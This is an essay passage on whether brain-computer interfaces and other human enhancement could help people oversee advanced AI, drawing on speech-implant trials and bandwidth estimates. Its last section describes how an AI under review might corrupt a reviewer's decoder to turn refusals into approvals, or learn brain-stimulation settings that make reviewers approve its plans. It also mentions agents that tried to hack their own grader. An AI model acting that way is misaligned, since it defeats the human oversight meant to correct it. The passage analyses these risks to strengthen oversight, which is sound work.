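Other routes are even slower or more speculative. Parents using IVF could select embryos whose genes suggest higher intelligence, but a child born in 2027 will not turn 20 until 2047. Gene therapy for adults would avoid that wait, but each of the many genes involved has only a tiny effect, so doctors might have to alter a great number of them safely in a living brain. Many of those genes may also have most of their effect before birth. Brain emulation would copy a person's brain into software, which could then run faster than the original. In 2024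 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each connection behaves. If an emulated person thought 1,000 times faster than everyone else, people would have to oversee that person as well as the AI.

### When the AI component does most of the thinking

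Musk expects that if someone's AI layer solved a problem, they would experience the answer as their own. Urban compares this to hunger, which people feel as their own although it comes from a part of the brain they do not consciously control. But this could make oversight worse. A reviewer who reads an AI comment on a screen knows where it came from and can doubt it. Automation bias is already a problem with such comments, and people would have even less reason to check a conclusion that felt like their own.

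An enhanced researcher might have to decide whether a company should train a new model. The AI component goes through 10,000 pages of test results, compares 500 plans and brings one to the researcher's awareness with a feeling of confidence. The researcher agrees. The plan arrived faster than it would have on a screen, but the researcher used no more judgment than someone who clicks "approve". On Chiodo and colleagues' scale, this is close to trivial monitoring, since the researcher can only let the plan go ahead or stop it.

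According to a summary on Muskwiki, an unofficial collection of his statements, Musk said on a 2024 podcast that people would give a superintelligence motivation rather than capability. His favourite comparison is with the brain's limbic system, which is involved in emotion and basic drives, and its cortex, which does most of the deliberate thinking. The limbic system cannot plan a meal, but hunger directs the cortex to plan one. So a less capable part can direct a more capable one, which is the best reason to think a person merged with AI might stay in charge.

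However, the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and die together, whereas an AI component might run on a company's servers and outlast its user. If it can send signals to the brain, it could also change the wishes that are meant to direct it. Altman wrote in his essay that the merge had already begun in 2017, without electrodes, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. That kind of merger gives machines more influence over people, and it is not obvious that people gain any over the machines. Musk no longer sounds confident that people will keep control. In the July interview he thought it unlikely that people would be in charge in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that he expects AI to control almost everything eventually.

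A company could check whether the person or the AI component made an important decision by disconnecting the component afterward. If the person can then explain the decision, give the main arguments against it and still agree with it, they probably made it themselves. The company could also plant a flaw in a plan that the component proposes and see whether the person notices it while connected. Purely biological enhancement largely avoids this problem because no second system takes part in the thinking, which is a good reason to prefer it if there is time.

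Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the future Altman describes would itself mean the extinction of the human species. That claim is too strong for modest enhancement, since someone who thinks faster but keeps their memories and values is still a person. The claim is more persuasive if the AI component does nearly everything, because whatever is in control may then have little in common with the people oversight was meant to protect.

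### Who gets enhanced, and who oversees them

Musk hopes enhancement would spread power widely. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* quotes him as wanting a "democratization of intelligence" to prevent a monopoly. If everyone had similar powers, he reasons, nobody could easily dominate the rest. But this works only if most people are enhanced at about the same time. A surgical team that implanted five people a day, 250 days a year, would treat 1,250 people a year. Reaching a billion people in ten years would take 80,000 such teams, so robots would have to do most of the work.

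Until then, a small enhanced group would oversee AI on behalf of everyone else, who might understand that group's decisions no better than they understand the AI's. The first members would probably be rich or work for an AI company that paid for the procedure. Buterin acknowledges the risk of inequality but thinks superintelligent AI that acts independently of people would be worse. He wants open-source, security-focused projects to lead the development of brain-computer interfaces so that outsiders can inspect them, but concedes that the leading projects are proprietary. A company that can read an implant's data, change its software or switch it off has power over the person whose judgment everyone else relies on.

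Unenhanced people would still have some ways to hold enhanced people to account. Voters and courts already supervise experts whose work they cannot follow, partly by listening to rival experts. Enhanced reviewers could act as rival experts if they worked for different organisations and had reasons to expose each other's mistakes. They would also need different AI components, since ten reviewers who all think with the same model may share its blind spots and be little better than one. Reviewers must also be able to refuse a new model, or resign, without losing the implant. Otherwise the company under review could take away their ability to understand its work when they objected to it.

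## Brain-computer interfaces and the capacity to oversee AI

Dozens of people who cannot move or speak normally now use brain-computer interfaces to type, talk or control a computer. Musk and others hope that later versions will help healthy people keep up with AI. That would require a device that improves on the abilities of a healthy person, and nobody has built one yet.

### From electrodes to words

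In 2023 a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the part of Casey Harrell's brain that controls the muscles of speech. Harrell has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and his speech is very hard to understand. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, explain what happens when he tries to say a sentence:

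1. The electrodes pick up voltages, which the system records 30,000 times a second. Software looks for the brief spikes that neurons produce when they fire and measures the strength of the signal.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that Harrell is trying to make each of the 39 speech sounds of American English.
3. A language model turns the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a screen displays them.
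4. When he finishes, a large language model helps choose between the best candidate sentences, and a synthetic copy of his former voice can read out the result.

AI therefore already does the decoding. The network in the second step is a transformer, the same type of model that chatbots use. Sounds alone are often ambiguous, so the language models use context to distinguish words such as "need" and "knead." To move a cursor, Harrell imagines moving his right hand, and another network converts the resulting brain activity into movement on the screen.

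All of this involves reading from the brain. Writing to it, which means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives something, is harder. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, have worked well for decades, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that people with electrode implants in their eyes all remain legally blind. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for controlling devices and decoding speech, both of which read from the brain, but its trial for restoring vision has not yet started.

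### What the trials have achieved

Speech implants have improved quickly. The first to work in a paralysed person, in 2021, had a 50-word vocabulary, and the systems of 2023 got about one word in four wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*. Harrell's system was already about 97 per cent accurate in 2024, but UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that he could use it only when a researcher came to set it up.

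He now uses it at home without them. Over nearly two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute, about eight times his speed with an interpreter or a head-controlled mouse.

The study's headline accuracy of more than 99 per cent comes from tests in which Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, making sounds as he spoke, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he finds less tiring, accuracy was 96.5 per cent at about 50 words per minute. In his own conversations, the system got 53 per cent of sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. The remaining 8 per cent or so, about 14,000 sentences, were wrong. This is an enormous improvement for someone who could barely communicate before, but a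 company would not want to approve its next AI model through such a system without a second check.

More than 90 per cent of Harrell's electrodes were still detecting neurons after 19 months. However, wires run from them through his skin, carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the equipment, and the computers fill a cart. Nobody yet knows how well the results would apply to other people.

Neuralink's wireless implant sits inside the skull. The company has more than 30 participants, and in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself. Some participants type 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis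 to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink wants to reach 140 with a separate speech trial. The company had not published peer-reviewed results from the speech trial by September, according to Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

Durability was a problem for Neuralink at first. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working in the first recipient. Both recipients could still use their implants, so an interface can lose many electrodes and still be usable. In a statement carried by Radio USA, Neuralink said that it had recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device, but with 30 participants, the true rate could still be as high as one in ten.

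Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading its electrodes into a blood vessel beside the brain. Blackwell (2026), in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, reports no safety events among six patients over twelve months. However, the signal is weaker because the electrodes are further from the neurons. Paradromics, a rival implant maker, says its own device exceeds 200 bits per second, 100 to 200 times Synchron's reported performance, which would put Synchron at about one or two bits per second.

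Other companies want to replace electrodes with ultrasound, which can detect the increase in blood flow to neurons when they fire. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas ultrasound could cover most of it. So far the company has published a detailed image of blood vessels through an intact skull, which is far short of decoding thoughts. Blood flow also takes a second or more to respond, so the method may be better at detecting a general state, such as tiredness, than at transmitting fast speech. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech, another ultrasound start-up, has raised $13.5 million. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and OpenAI has backed, is also working on ultrasound, so the head of a leading AI laboratory has a stake in this approach.

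### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, regardless of how people express themselves. They therefore disagree with Musk's bandwidth argument for Neuralink, which assumes that fingers and voices limit how fast people can communicate.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. To find the rate for a typist, Zheng and Meister multiply three numbers:

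2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A random letter of the alphabet would carry about 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that the average character adds only about one bit. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down dramatically when they copy random letters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text.

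The same method works for tasks that need almost no movement:

| Task | How the rate is calculated | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing 120 words per minute | 10 characters per second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second, 1 bit each | 28 to 45 |

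By this measure, Harrell communicates at 4.7 bits per second. Neuralink's target of 140 words per minute would be about 11.7 bits per second, slightly less than the 13 that Zheng and Meister give for someone narrating a presentation. Even if the company succeeds, its users will be able to talk to a computer only about as fast as healthy people already can.

People use roughly one bit in every 100 million that reach them. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, which adds up to 1.6 billion for the whole eye. This is a serious problem for the bandwidth argument, because a reviewer's eyes already deliver far more information than the reviewer can use, and an implant would add to the surplus. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

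Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would raise it enormously. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and reviewing AI's work is a conscious task.

The result also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words. Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in implants, prefers a range of 10 to 50. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he adds that a device may need to record a great deal of data to extract a little information. A speed camera, for example, needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters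 on a number plate. This is a good argument for putting more electrodes in the brain of someone like Harrell, but it doesn't show that a healthy person would have more information to send through them.

A stronger objection, raised in Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed. Nobody has measured such a stream. The cube and card results make a very fast one less likely, since competitors who only have to look and remember are barely quicker than typists. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring early gains and then diminishing returns, because people still have to form each thought and decide whether to express it.

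Even so, ten bits per second is fast enough for a person to order a training run stopped, though it is harder to learn enough to know when to give that order.

### Reading what 30,000 agents write

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic did in August, and each writes 50 tokens per second. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word. The rate of 50 is an assumption, but the rest is arithmetic:

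- The agents write 30,000 × 50, or 1.5 million tokens per second.
- That is 1.125 million words per second, or 67.5 million per minute.
- At 250 words per minute, reading all of it would take 270,000 people at once.

Since the agents run around the clock and people work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the company would need more than 1.1 million employees to cover every shift. If an implant let everyone read ten times as fast, the company would still need 27,000 people reading at any moment, or over 113,000 employees in total.

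A tenfold gain is also extremely optimistic. Zheng and Meister cite research in which speed readers reached about 700 words per minute but understood less of what they read. The implant would have to let people read 2,500 words per minute with no loss of understanding.

The calculation overstates the problem in some ways. Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools or people, and if they wrote only a tenth of the time, 27,000 ordinary readers would be enough. Much of what they write is also repetitive. But the calculation also understates the problem, because it leaves out the time needed to check whether the work is right.

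Most importantly, it leaves out the methods companies actually use, which are sampling and summaries:

| What people read | Speed in words per minute | Readers needed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 250 | 270,000 |
| Everything, with an implant | 2,500 | 27,000 |
| A random 1 per cent | 250 | 2,700 |
| Summaries a thousandth as long | 250 | 270 |

Summaries reduce the reading a hundred times more than the implant does, and they need no surgery. The real difficulty is that an AI system decides what they leave out. Reading ten times as many summaries does not help a person notice a fact that all of them omit. Someone has to compare a few summaries with the full records, which takes care more than speed.

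### Faster communication and better judgment

Angle describes an imaginary carnival game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. A paralysed player could take part through an AI system that says "It's a cat", and the player would answer "Left". Each answer is a single bit, so even a very slow interface could carry it. Angle complains that this removes all the fun. For oversight, the loss would be more serious, because a player who never sees the picture cannot tell whether the AI has identified it correctly.

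Zheng and Meister recommend something similar for blind people, with a computer describing the important parts of a scene in words. That is sensible when the computer is only a helper, but a person reviewing the computer's own work needs some access to the evidence behind its description, and the judgment to weigh it.

No implant has improved judgment, memory or attention in a healthy person. Current trials enrol people with paralysis, speech loss or blindness, and measure whether the device restores an ability. Researchers have passed weak electric currents through the scalps of healthy volunteers, with mixed results for memory and attention. Implants have not even made communication faster for healthy people, who can already speak nearly three times as fast as Harrell.

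Reviewers might benefit more from being able to attend to several things at once than from reading faster. Meister told Scientific American that nobody really knows why people can do only one thing at a time, and that if they could think 1,000 thoughts in parallel, their slowness would be much less puzzling. Someone who could follow 50 agents at once would be a far better supervisor than someone who switched between 50 windows. But if an interface delivered 50 streams of text to a brain that can handle only one, the reviewer would still have to work through them one at a time.

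A larger working memory would also help. The reviewer who missed the refund fault among 1,000 lines might have seen it if they could have held the whole change in mind. Nobody knows how to build a device that expands working memory, and Jiang gives reasons to doubt that anyone could upload a skill. A pianist's ability depends on the pianist's own hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes, so copying the pattern of activity from one brain to another would not make the second person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to upload. A reviewer's skill seems to combine factual knowledge of the program with a habit of suspicion learned from seeing programs fail.

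Today's interfaces help oversight modestly by keeping capable people on the team, though they don't make anyone more capable than they were. Harrell's interface lets him keep doing skilled work, and an experienced engineer with the same illness could use one to continue reviewing code.

### Errors, attacks and influence

A brain-computer interface puts another AI system, the decoder, between the reviewer's decision and the company's computers. Decoders combine the brain signal with an estimate of what the person is likely to say, which usually makes them more accurate. But because refusals are rare, this could also make decoders worst at transmitting them, and oversight exists to allow reviewers to refuse.

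A decoder trained on the choices of Claude Code's users, who approve 97 per cent of prompts, would start from odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of "approve". If a reviewer meant to refuse and the brain signal fitted "refuse" ten times better than "approve", the odds would still be about 3 to 1 for "approve", and the decoder would report the opposite of what the reviewer wanted. A company could prevent this by giving both answers equal starting odds and asking the reviewer to confirm through a different channel. Harrell does something similar when he uses his eyes to correct a sentence decoded from his speech signals. But each confirmation takes time, and reviewers may come to approve their own decoded words as reflexively as they approve an agent's commands.

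An attacker could cause the same reversal on purpose. Harrell's equipment consists of several networked computers, and wireless implants also have a radio link, so a company would have to protect every part of the system. Someone who altered the decoding software could turn refusals into approvals while the screen displayed what the reviewer had intended. The attacker might be the AI under review, since OpenAI's agents have already tried to hack their own grader. If all the reviewers used the same maker's device, one weakness could compromise every approval. A button on a separate machine is much easier to secure, although it is slower.

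Neural data can reveal more than a person chooses to say. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth interface to a side-channel probe, which extracts secrets from signals a system gives off by accident. Such an interface might pick up fatigue, emotion, or a word someone considered and rejected. An employer with access to this data could learn which reviewers had doubts about a new model before they voiced them, and assign the decision to someone else. Harrell can switch on a privacy mode that stops the recording, but the researchers save his other sessions and use them to train later decoders. A reviewer at an AI company would need at least the same switch, and a guarantee that they would not be penalized for using it.

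Some of this information could also improve oversight. If the device detected that a reviewer had stopped paying attention, it could pause approvals until they had rested, which would address a problem that training has failed to fix. The warning should go to the reviewer rather than to a manager, who could use the same data to find out which reviewers are easiest to pressure.

The leading communication implants only read brain activity, which for now limits how much the machine can influence the person. Their language models can still affect what people say by suggesting a likely sentence that people accept because it is close enough to what they meant. Devices that stimulate the brain could influence people much more. Deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, sometimes has the unintended effect of changing a patient's mood or making them more impulsive. If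 an AI system could adjust a reviewer's stimulation and was rewarded when the reviewer approved its plans, it might learn which settings made approval more likely. The reviewer would probably notice only that the plans had started to seem more convincing.

A company that used such devices would therefore have to prevent the AI under review from controlling them, and have some reviewers without implants judge the same plans. It would also need to arrange for the devices to keep working if their maker closed. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies behind the eye implants have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.
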